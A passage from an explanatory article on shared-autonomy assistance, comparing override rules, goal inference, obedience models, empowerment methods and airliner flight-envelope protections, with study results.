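Constant assistance was more competitive in Lunar Lander, the rocket game, where the landing pad appeared in one of nine places. The noisy user landed successfully 21% of the time alone, 75% with constant assistance and 83% with the rule. For the laggy user, the figures were 61%, 92% and 100%. The expert always succeeded alone and with the rule, but only 93.3% of the time with constant assistance.

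Eight people new to the game then played 270 rounds each, split equally between playing alone, playing with constant assistance and playing with the rule. They did not know which of the three was active.

| Outcome | Alone | Constant assistance | Dominance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the pad | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
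| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The rule gave by far the most successful landings, but people crashed more than twice as often with it as with constant assistance. Constant assistance mostly failed by keeping the rocket in the air until time ran out or setting it down in the wrong place. On these figures, constant assistance is better only if a crash is more than about six times as bad as failing to land on the pad. A crash probably isn't that bad in a video game, but it certainly is in an aircraft with people on board.

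The players also rated the rule higher than constant assistance for ease, control and how much their inputs affected the rocket. McMahan and colleagues report that the rule did about as well as no assistance on the last of these.

Eight people is a small sample, but the difference in landings is too large to be due to chance. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to constant assistance. McMahan and colleagues set the noise level to 0.2, which they call the best setting in the earlier work, but Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for their main Lunar Lander results with simulated users. Yoneda and colleagues found that success rises with the noise level up to a peak and then falls, so constant assistance might have done better at another setting.

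### A price on every intervention

The older approach, a penalty on every intervention, comes in several versions. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, subtract a fixed penalty from the assistant's reward during training whenever its action differs from the user's. A second version gives the assistant a fixed number of overrides per game, after which every command goes through. A third adjusts the penalty automatically to aim for a chosen rate of intervention, so a user can ask to lose control no more than, say, 10% of the time.

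Tan and colleagues tested all three on simulated users. The fixed penalty did best. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it brought a noisy player close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of its actions. The self-adjusting version tended to intervene often even when the researchers set a low rate, and they concede it does not suit people who want very little help.

A penalty blocks different overrides than the dominance test does. Suppose an assistant must expect a gain of at least 50 before it acts. It would still steer all three drivers back, because the average gain is 64, even though one of them would lose. It would not make a correction worth 40 to every driver. The dominance test would block the first override and allow the second.

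McMahan and colleagues compared the two approaches in Lunar Lander, using the same simple type of neural network for both assistants. The noisy user landed 83% of the time with the rule and 58% with the penalty, while the laggy user landed 96% of the time with the rule and 76% with the penalty. Crashes were also rarer with the rule, at 0.7% against 4% for the noisy user and 0% against 8% for the laggy one. This is good evidence for the rule as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring agreement between goals, because the rule also used an expert's action values at every step.

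People may dislike being overridden even when the result is better. The penalty accounts for this, whereas the rule assumes that they lose nothing by it. A designer could combine the two by allowing an override only if it gains more than some minimum under every goal. This minimum would also guard against small errors in the action values.

### Who acts next?

These action values still assume that an expert acts next, but the people in the rocket study were beginners. Suppose a beginner fires the main engine hard, close to the ground. An expert could still save the landing, so the command is worth 90 under every goal, while the assistant's gentler burn is worth 85. The rule therefore does not override the command, and the beginner crashes. This could explain some of the crashes in the human study, although McMahan and colleagues did not examine it.

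The assistant can still intervene at the next step if the command has become bad under every goal, but in a fast machine that may be too late. The assumption can also justify a harmful override if the assistant starts a manoeuvre that only an expert could finish.

Any shared-autonomy method that relies on an expert's action values has the weakness of assuming access to an expert policy. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), a method for helping people without eroding their skill, states that all shared-autonomy methods make this assumption, but the filter that Broad and colleagues built from predicted paths needed no expert.

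The obvious fix is to compute the values for the actual user, which requires a model of how that user behaves. Tan and colleagues trained their assistants with simulated users, so the assistants learned from the consequences of a clumsy user's next moves. Yoneda and colleagues warn that if the simulated user is wrong, the assistant may be incompatible with real people. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistant that learns to add a correction to each command without being given the user's goals or policy, though it still needs a signal of task success during training.

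### What the theorem covers

McMahan and colleagues also offer a theorem with two guarantees. For a nearly perfect user, the rule should do no worse than the user alone. For a very poor one, it should do no worse than the assistant alone. Most people are somewhere in between. For them, the proof provides only a general bound:

$$J_{\text{rule}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{user}}-\beta R\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}D$$

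$J$ is the total discounted reward a policy can expect, $R$ is the range of the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount. $\beta$ is how often the assistant intervenes, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is how far its choices differ from the user's, from 0 to 2. With a discount of 0.99, a reward range of 1, an intervention rate of 0.1 and a difference of 1, the bound guarantees only that the rule does at most 980 points worse than the user alone. No two policies can differ by more than 100 points with those rewards, so the bound excludes nothing here.

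The guarantee for very poor users has a more basic problem. Its proof assumes that when the assistant does not override, its action is no better than the user's for any goal. But it follows only that the assistant's action is no better for at least one goal. In the three-driver example, suppose the driver at the wheel wants to drive on and always chooses the worst action for that goal. The assistant still does not override, because its action is no better for the shoulder goal, and this driver ends up 100 points worse off than if the assistant had been in charge. The guarantee holds only if the user's commands are bad under all the goals on the list.

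The guarantee for nearly perfect users is sounder. If a command is the best one for the user's goal, no alternative can beat it under that goal, so the score never reaches 1 as long as the goal is on the list. For ordinary users, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### The missing goal and the odd one

An override that is right for every goal on the designer's list can still be wrong for a goal the designer left out. If the car's designer had not thought of failing engines, the list would contain only driving on and taking the next exit. The score would be 1, and the car would steer the third driver back into traffic.

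When an assistant edits text, it is easy to overlook goals that would make an override wrong. One of Mirsky's examples of intelligent disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But if the user is a lawyer quoting someone else's contract, errors included, it is better to leave the wording alone, and the dismissal is a strong hint that the user has such a goal.

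McMahan and colleagues reply that the assistant can work with stand-in goals when it doesn't know the real ones. In Reacher, they sampled stand-in targets from the positions the arm might reach next. The noisy user still improved from 1.6 hits a minute to 2.9, compared with 3.3 when the assistant had the true range of targets. The expert's rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0, but that drop may not mean much. With targets restricted to a line, the ordinary rule apparently raised the expert's rate from 17.7 to 20.0, so the figures may vary by one or two hits a minute between runs.

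Stand-ins work in Reacher because every goal there is a place, and a program can sample places. It is much less clear how to sample the reasons a person might have for leaving an error in a contract. The method of Yoneda and colleagues has a related difficulty, because it assumes that the expert demonstrations include whatever the user wants to do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) says that assistance with single actions, which needs no explicit guess at the goal, improves how people carry out an individual action. That fairly describes help with steadying a rocket, but it is only a small part of what someone editing a contract needs.

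Making the list longer creates the opposite problem, because each added goal can rule out an override. Even the guide dog's refusal would be ruled out if the list included running into the road because the handler has heard a child fall there. In Reacher, the laggy user's performance with the rule declined slightly as the researchers raised the number of possible targets from 1 to 1,000, though it never fell significantly below the user's performance alone. Those targets lie in the same plane and have a lot in common, so a few very unusual goals could rule out more overrides than a thousand similar ones.

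As future work, McMahan and colleagues propose weighting the goals by how likely they are, or removing the unlikely ones. Weighting alone would not bring the score to 1. If the shoulder goal has a weight of 1% and the other two share the rest, the score rises from 1/3 to 0.98. The designer then has to either accept a score below 1 or delete the shoulder goal. Either choice means that some drivers with failing engines will be steered back into traffic, and requires an estimate of what the driver probably wants.

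One of the first direct follow-ups, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), took that route. It presents BRACE, an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's goal and learns how much to help from that estimate. The paper reports a 6.3% higher success rate and 41% more efficient paths than the best earlier methods, and the dominance rule was one of its two main comparisons. It also concludes that an assistant should help less when the goal is uncertain and more when the surroundings leave little room for error. An assistant following that advice would steer firmly away from a wall, as it would under the dominance test, but it could still help a little beside an open shoulder, where the test allows no help.

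## When does guessing the goal work better than enforcing limits?

A safety filter can stop a robot arm from knocking over a cup, but it cannot help anyone pick the cup up. To do that, an assistant needs some idea of which object the person wants. Such help can matter a great deal to disabled people who steer an arm with a small joystick, because the joystick moves only part of the arm at a time, so every reach takes a long series of commands. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a framework for sharing control of moving robots, notes that stating a goal can be difficult or even impossible for some people, such as those using a brain interface. The assistant then has to work out the goal from their commands.

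### From commands to a guess

Goal inference starts with a list of possible goals. Suppose a robot hand is at the edge of a table, with a cup ahead on the left and a canteen ahead on the right. The program lists both objects as possible goals and gives each an initial probability of 0.5.

The program also needs a model of how a person with each goal would steer. A common model assumes that people usually give efficient commands but sometimes give poor ones, and that a command becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

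$$P(u\mid g)=\frac{e^{-C_g(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-C_g(u')}}$$

Here $C_g(u)$ is the total cost, such as time and effort, of reaching goal $g$ if the person begins with command $u$. The denominator makes the probabilities add to 1. Suppose that, for someone who wants the cup, $C_g(u)$ is 1 higher for "forward" than for "left", and 2 higher for "right" than for "left". The model then gives a probability of 0.67 to left, 0.24 to forward and 0.09 to right. For someone who wants the canteen, the probabilities of left and right are swapped.

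After each command, the program updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the goals that made the command likely:

$$P(g\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

| Command | Probability if the goal is the cup | Probability if the goal is the canteen | Estimate for the cup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Forward | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
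| Left | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

"Forward" doesn't change the estimate, because it is equally likely under both goals. The final "right" lowers the estimate only back to 0.88, because it might be a slip. If the model had assumed flawless steering, that one command would have permanently ruled out the cup.

The program must count only the person's commands as evidence. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, warn of a feedback loop if it also counts the arm's assisted movements. A program that guessed that the person wanted the cup would move the arm towards it, treat that movement as evidence for the guess, and become more confident without any new information.

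### Waiting for confidence, or helping with every goal

Once it has an estimate, the simplest assistant waits until one goal is likely enough, then helps with that goal alone. Roboticists call this predict-then-act. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot in the example would do nothing until the third command. On a crowded table, it might wait until the hand had nearly arrived. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues measured this delay in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), in which people used a robot arm to spear food. Predict-then-act took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the time.

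Their own method helps from the start by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals at once:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \sum_{g}P(g)\,C_g(a)$$

$C_g(a)$ is now the cost of reaching goal $g$ if the robot takes action $a$ next. Suppose the cup is 45 degrees to the left, the canteen is 45 degrees to the right, and the cost is proportional to the distance left to travel. At even odds, the robot moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both. When the estimated probability that the goal is the cup reaches 0.88, it heads about 37 degrees to the left. If the hand is directly between the two objects, the pulls toward them cancel at even odds and the robot waits for the person.

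This is the averaging rule from the three-drivers example, except that the probabilities now come from the person's commands. It will still worsen the outcome for an unlikely goal to improve it for a likely one, which fails the dominance test. But the person can push back with further commands, which change the probabilities.

Calculating the ideal action exactly would take too long, because the program would have to account for every command the person might give later and what each might reveal about the goal. Javdani and his co-authors therefore assume that the goal will become clear at the next step. This shortcut, called hindsight optimisation, lets the program respond 50 times a second. It also means that the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants, which the researchers regard as an advantage because people find it frustrating when a machine uses them as a source of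 answers.

### Faster, with less control

In the 2015 study, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried the all-goals method and a conventional predict-then-act method that blends the person's command with the robot's, giving the robot's command more weight as the hand nears an object. They finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021) with the all-goals method.

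Participants also noticed that they were faster with the all-goals method, yet they leaned towards blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (all goals), though with ten people this was not significantly different from neutral. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant who had become quicker with the all-goals method said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

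Recordings of the joysticks suggest why people disagreed. Some of those who liked the all-goals method let the robot move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, even where it would have moved the same way had it known their goal, so its route bothered them more than its guess.

The 2017 feeding study tested the all-goals method on a harder task. The researchers analysed data from 22 people without disabilities, who used a type of robot arm sold to disabled people to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled two directions at a time, so people had to keep switching between three modes with a button. They tried direct control, blending, the all-goals method and a fully automatic arm that chose the bite.

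With the all-goals method, people got their bite more often and more quickly than with direct control or blending. This time they also liked it better than blending and ranked it higher, but they still felt less in control. The automatic arm was the fastest, but participants tended to prefer direct control. One complained that the automatic arm "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Opinions of the all-goals method probably improved because the feeding task was harder. Picking up a block with two joysticks is fairly easy, so people gain little by giving up control. In the feeding task, the slowest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which people had to do first whichever bite they wanted. The all-goals method turned it straight away, and participants named this as the most useful help. An assistant that followed the dominance test could have done the same, so a good part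 of the benefit did not depend on guessing the goal.

Even when the system guessed the right bite, the position it got from the camera was sometimes slightly off. When people tried to correct the fork, the system kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the arm should detect such corrections and reduce its help.

They also used goal inference to keep a robot out of a person's way. Twenty-eight people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes, and a person and the robot could not work on the same box at once. Compared with a predict-then-act robot, the all-goals robot left people idle for less time and came within 8 centimetres of their hands less often. Total completion times were mixed, because the predict-then-act robot could plan a more efficient movement once it had settled on a box.

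### Leaving good-enough commands alone

Both methods so far need a list of goals and a model of the user. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without either. Their assistant discards every action that is much worse than the best one, then plays whichever remaining action is most similar to the user's. An action $a$ survives if

$$Q(s,a)-Q_{\min}\ \ge\ (1-\tau)\,(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min})$$

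$Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst actions available, and $\tau$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose the worst action is worth 0, the best 100 and the user's 50. With a tolerance of 0.6, the cut-off is 40 and the user's command goes through. With a tolerance of 0.2, the cut-off is 80, so the assistant replaces the command with the most similar action worth at least 80. The rule has the same form as a safety filter, but it checks whether an action is nearly as good as the best one instead of whether it is safe.

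The values still depend on the goal, which the assistant cannot see. Reddy and his co-authors therefore give a neural network both the state of the machine and the user's command. In the rocket-landing game, the network learns by trial and error. It loses points for speed and tilt, and at the end of each attempt it receives a signal for whether the rocket landed in the right place. It learns that a user who keeps pressing left usually has a landing pad on the left, and so infers the goal without representing it explicitly.

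This approach works to a limited extent. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed 15% of the time alone and 29% with the assistant, while the assistant alone landed 3% of the time. Twelve people also landed more often and crashed less with the assistant than without it. Even with its help, they crashed more often than the assistant did alone, but the assistant alone seldom found the pad. Some participants found its behaviour inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

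The researchers then tested whether giving the assistant more information, so it could guess the goal explicitly, would help. In one version, a second network, trained on recordings of the slow-reacting pilot, predicted the landing place from a known range of possibilities. In another, the assistant used Bayesian inference with a model of the pilot. Both beat the version that received only the raw command, and Bayesian inference did best. The model assumed a nearly optimal pilot, which was close enough to the truth for accurate guesses. Reddy and colleagues conclude that designers should use Bayesian inference when they have an approximately correct model of the user, and a trained predictor when they know only the range of goals.

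The version without explicit assumptions still makes implicit ones about how users express their goals. In one test, the pilot fired only the side thrusters, to point towards the pad. When flying with this pilot, an assistant trained with it landed 46% of the time, but one trained with the slow-reacting pilot never landed in 100 attempts. The second assistant's network had learned how one kind of user expresses a goal, and it misinterpreted commands from a user who expressed it differently.

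Four people also tested the method on a real quadrotor drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The assistant could locate the pad but had no information about which object the person had to film. Assisted users turned the camera first and then mostly left the flying to the assistant. They could easily express the goal with a few early commands, and the rest of the task was the same for every goal.

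### Should a robot obey?

A person who uses the same machine every day also reveals lasting preferences. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed what a robot should do with this information. In their model, a person orders one of several actions in each round, and the robot either carries out the order or does something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows the preferences, which are a set of weights $\theta$ on the features $\phi$ of each action:

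$$R(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a),\qquad P(\text{order }a)\propto e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

$R(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how careless the person is. When $\beta$ is near zero, the person always orders the best action, and when it is very high, the orders are random.

Suppose the owner of a coffee machine drinks coffee black but presses the sugar button by mistake one time in ten. A machine that always obeys gets the coffee right 90% of the time. A machine that infers the owner's preference treats each order as evidence of it. If it starts with even odds, three orders for black coffee raise the odds that the owner prefers it black to 729 to 1. A press of the sugar button lowers them to 81 to 1, so the machine still makes black coffee. Its success rate approaches 100% because the owner's preference stays the same even though the mistakes vary.

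Milli and her co-authors prove this advantage in general. The best inferring robot averages over all possible preferences, weighted by their probability given the orders so far, and chooses the best action for that average. If its model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and it does better unless the person never errs. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Its advantage is largest with careless people, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

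How obedient the robot is at first depends on how it infers people's preferences. A robot that averages over possible preferences relies on prior beliefs about what people want, which can lead it to overrule the first order. A robot that uses maximum likelihood ignores prior beliefs and picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of the preference weights, this robot follows the first order whenever some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice, and it is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that infers preferences.

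Maximum likelihood also works when the designer misjudges how careless the person is. If the designer sets $\beta$, the estimate of carelessness, too high, the robot overestimates all the weights by the same factor, so it still ranks the actions the same way. The averaging robot can go wrong, because the more careless it assumes the person is, the less that person's commands change its prior beliefs.

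Leaving out something the person cares about is much more dangerous. Suppose the coffee machine can add zero, one or two spoons of sugar, and in its model the coffee's value rises or falls in proportion to the sugar. Two spoons are then best for people who like sugar, and none for people who dislike it. One spoon is never the best choice, so the machine won't make it, however often the owner asks. The dominance test would allow this order, because neither alternative is better than one spoon under both preferences.

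In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, sometimes so often that plain obedience would have served the person better. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but they eventually gained the full advantage over plain obedience. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

Milli and colleagues offer a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing that order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should reproduce nearly every order. If it does not, the robot goes on obeying. The coffee machine, for example, would fail this check as soon as somebody ordered one spoon. In simulation, the check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not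 worsen the results of the others after the trial period.

These results come from proofs and simulations in which people's preferences never change. If an owner who takes black coffee every morning orders sugar for a guest, the command is unusual but correct, and a machine that infers goals would override it with great confidence. The researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience for now, because any model of human preferences will be wrong somewhere.

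### Keeping options open

An assistant can also help by giving the person more options, without guessing which one they will take. Researchers measure options with empowerment, which is the amount of influence that someone's actions can have on the future. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)}\ I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

$A$ is a sequence of actions starting in state $s$, and $S_T$ is the state in which it ends. The mutual information $I$ measures how much an observer who knows the actions learns about the end state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct end states the person can reach. A person who is boxed in can reach only one position, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If moving a block lets them reach eight positions, empowerment rises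 to 3 bits.

Du and her co-authors give an example in which a robot can open four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person to use, and two lead to the same place. A robot that maximises empowerment opens only the two doors that add new destinations. A robot that wrongly guesses the person's destination opens the wrong door.

The researchers compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

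| Assistant | Success, corner | Average steps, corner | Success, centre | Average steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals, true goal listed | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two goals, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every position listed | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

The step counts cover successful trials only. When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was clearly better, since it succeeded every time and took about half as many steps in the centre. Without such a list, its success rate in the centre fell to about half. Listing every position ensured that the goal was not missing, but left the assistant too uncertain to help well. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but it spent time opening up routes the person did not need.

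Every failure happened because the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed for the rest of the trial. A real person would probably shout or wave, so the gap might be smaller in practice. The failure is still serious, because acting on the wrong guess removed the only means of correcting it.

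The researchers then had 20 people each play 50 rounds of the rocket game with each of two assistants. Both assistants learned by a method based on Reddy and colleagues' work, and one also received a bonus for empowerment. Computing true empowerment takes too long during a live game, so the program instead simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the rocket's final positions varied.

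Players landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the assistant made parts of the task easier. Ratings of control were higher too, but not significantly so after correcting for the number of questions asked. The study did not include an assistant that explicitly inferred the goal, so it does not show which approach works better with real people.

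The bonus helped because a steady rocket gives the player more control over where it goes. When the bonus was too large, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because a rocket has far more possible futures in the air than on the ground. Landing was the purpose of the game, but it meant giving up options. Many ordinary goals, such as signing a contract or sending a letter, also require giving up options.

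In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue that the earlier method scales poorly to complex tasks and doesn't necessarily help people reach the goals they want. They instead measure the influence of the actions a person actually takes, which they call effective empowerment. Their assistant can handle a cooperative cooking game, and the coding assistant Empower applies the same general idea to programming. Their proof that effective empowerment helps people gain reward assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The proof also concerns the average over those goals, so it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help someone with a particular goal.

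### The person standing nearby

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a similar grid in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 layouts, trained assistants to help the user, and checked whether the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted randomly.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost influence, empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost influence, goal inference |
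|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent blocks | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent blocks | 56% | 61% |
| Move any block | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the block in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

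The two approaches did not differ significantly when the assistant could only move adjacent blocks. When the assistant had more power, goal inference did far more damage than the empowerment approach. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to reduce that noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant using it benefited less from freezing the bystander. The simulated people followed fixed rules and could not complain or adapt, but the result is still a reason for caution about giving a goal-inferring assistant strong powers.

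An obvious fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the calculation gets harder with every additional bystander.

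### Choosing an approach, and combining them

The case for goal inference is strongest when the designer can list every goal, the list is short, and people's early commands reveal which goal they want. Three bites on a plate meet these conditions, but a document that someone is editing does not. The harm from a wrong guess also matters. A person can usually steer a robot hand back from the wrong cup, but the simulated person on the grid could do nothing about a block on the goal.

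The choice also depends on how much help the person needs. Enforcing limits works well for someone who can do the task and mainly needs protection from accidents. The maze users in Chaubey and colleagues' study and the racing drivers in Oh and colleagues' study were in this position, and both benefited from filters that did not guess where they wanted to go. Javdani and his co-authors point out that such filters generally rely on the person being able to control all of the machine's movements at once. Someone who can move only two joints of an arm at a time needs the machine to add movements of its own, which a filter that only corrects commands cannot do.

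Empowerment suits cases between these two, where obstacles block the person and nobody can list the possible goals. It works best if the person can finish the task alone once the obstacles are gone. When finishing means giving up options, as in landing a rocket, the assistant needs a reason besides empowerment to stop keeping those options open.

The approaches also fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Du and colleagues observe that empowerment would have helped where their goal-inferring assistant failed, because moving the block off the goal gives the waiting person more places to go. An assistant could follow its guess of the person's goal while they make progress and switch to empowerment when they get stuck.

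A more common hybrid guesses the goal and limits how the robot can reach it. *Robot Trajectron V2* describes shared control in which the system estimates the user's goal, plans a collision-free path to it, and then combines that plan with the user's command. If the guess is wrong, the robot still goes to the wrong place, but it should not hit anything on the way.

Guler and colleagues' robot arm, which applies its barrier condition after blending, works on this principle. The assistant guides the arm towards a target object, but guides it less strongly when the person steers elsewhere. Ten people used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes into a basket among obstacles. They tried it with and without goal guidance, and with three ways of handling obstacles: ignoring them, penalising closeness to them, or enforcing the barrier.

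Guidance without the barrier tended to cause more collisions than no guidance. Adding the barrier reduced collisions, but people had the fewest with the barrier alone. Most versions succeeded about 80% of the time, so guidance didn't measurably improve success either. Participants' preferences split between the hybrid and the unassisted arm. The hybrid had the best average rating for workload, control and safety combined, but with ten participants, none of the differences in that rating was statistically significant.

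## Should the user be able to overrule the correction?

Guler and colleagues' robot arm eases its guidance when the person steers away from the target, but it keeps its barrier around obstacles no matter how hard the person pushes. The designer of any such limit has to decide whether a user who insists should be able to override it. Airliners have the longest record with both answers. Since 1988, Airbus has sold airliners whose computers keep the pilot within fixed limits, while Boeing's 777, in service since 1995, lets the pilot override its limits.

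### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's limits are hard, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them while the protection is working. A committee of airline pilots led by Captain Ron Rogers listed the A330's limits in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), a report by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. Load in the table means lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 g in level flight.

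| Quantity | Furthest the pilot can go in normal law |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the stall, which varies with weight and flap setting |
| Load | +2.5 g to −1 g with flaps up, +2 g to 0 g with flaps out |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° |
| Speed | 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum operating speed |

The bank limit matches the load limit, because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank takes about 2.5 g. Even an Airbus resists a steep bank before blocking it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online safety encyclopedia, a pilot must keep holding the stick over to stay banked beyond 33 degrees, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot lets go.

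The 777 has soft limits, which warn or resist but which the pilot can override. Under the design philosophy quoted by SKYbrary, the system tells the pilot that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal range, but "the ability to do so is not precluded". Niedermeier and Lambregts's *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* explains that the resistance comes through the control column. Pilots normally trim the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. The 777 does not let them trim below a minimum speed, so anyone flying slower has to keep pulling, and the pull gets heavier close to the stall. Pilots can also disconnect the main flight computers altogether with a guarded overhead switch. The system does less to protect the structure, because the column gets heavier but there is no warning when the load passes 2.5 g.

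Philosophy explains only part of the difference between Airbus and Boeing. When an Airbus pilot releases the stick, the aircraft tends to hold its path and let its speed drift. Aviation rules require an aircraft to return to its trimmed speed, so Airbus needed the protections to show regulators that its design was equally safe. Boeing kept the conventional return to trimmed speed. Rogers's committee also mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a control as small as Airbus's sidestick, and adds that Airbus may have had no choice.

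### Pulling up in Seattle and Toulouse

The committee tested both designs. Four of its members flew a 777-300 at Boeing's test centre in Seattle, and three of them flew an A330-200 at Airbus's in Toulouse. They practised escaping from controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft towards the ground without realising it. The pilot descended at 1,500 feet per minute, then applied full thrust at a set height and pulled up.

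They compared two ways of pulling up. The standard one, which an industry task force had recommended for airliners generally, raises the nose smoothly at about 3 degrees per second. For the quick one, the A330 pilot pulled the stick all the way back and held it there, while the 777 pilot pulled hard but had to watch a marker on the display that shows the highest safe pitch.

| Aircraft and configuration | Pull-up | Pitch rate | Height lost | Time below starting height |
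|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, ready to land, 145 knots | Smooth | 3.2°/s | 75 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, ready to land, 145 knots | Full back stick | 6.0°/s | 35 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps and wheels up, 250 knots | Smooth | 3.2°/s | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps and wheels up, 250 knots | Full back stick | 5.5°/s | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| 777, ready to land, 150 knots | Smooth | 4.0°/s | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, ready to land, 150 knots | Quick | 7.6°/s | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
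| 777, flaps and wheels up, 300 knots | Smooth | 3.5°/s | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps and wheels up, 300 knots | Quick | 6.0°/s | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

The first two rows follow the report's text and graph. Its data table gives 82 and 52 feet for the same runs, so full back stick saved 30 feet according to the table and 40 according to the text and graph. The lead then grew. By the time the smoothly flown A330 had climbed back to its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet higher in the landing configuration and 172 feet higher with the flaps up. For the 777, the leads were 50 and 140 feet.

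In the landing configuration, the 777 lost more height with the quick pull than with the smooth one, which the simulator had not predicted. The pilot had raised the nose to 30 degrees, and the stall warning went off. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, although it was at full thrust. Its speed was only 105 knots.

The difference between 35 and 67 feet does not show that hard limits work better. The 777 lost less height than the A330 when both pilots pulled smoothly in the landing configuration. The aircraft also differed in weight and pitch rate, and each row describes a single run. The committee found no distinct advantage for either design in raw performance, but it did find that pilots got more consistent results in the A330 and reached the target pull-up sooner. Familiarity may have helped, since all three A330 pilots held ratings on the similar A320 and none of the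 four pilots had a rating on the 777.

Despite this, the committee preferred Boeing's soft limits. It called this preference a subjective judgement, based on the premise that pilots may one day need performance the designers did not expect them to need. The flight tests were not designed to evaluate that premise.

### Pulling without hesitation

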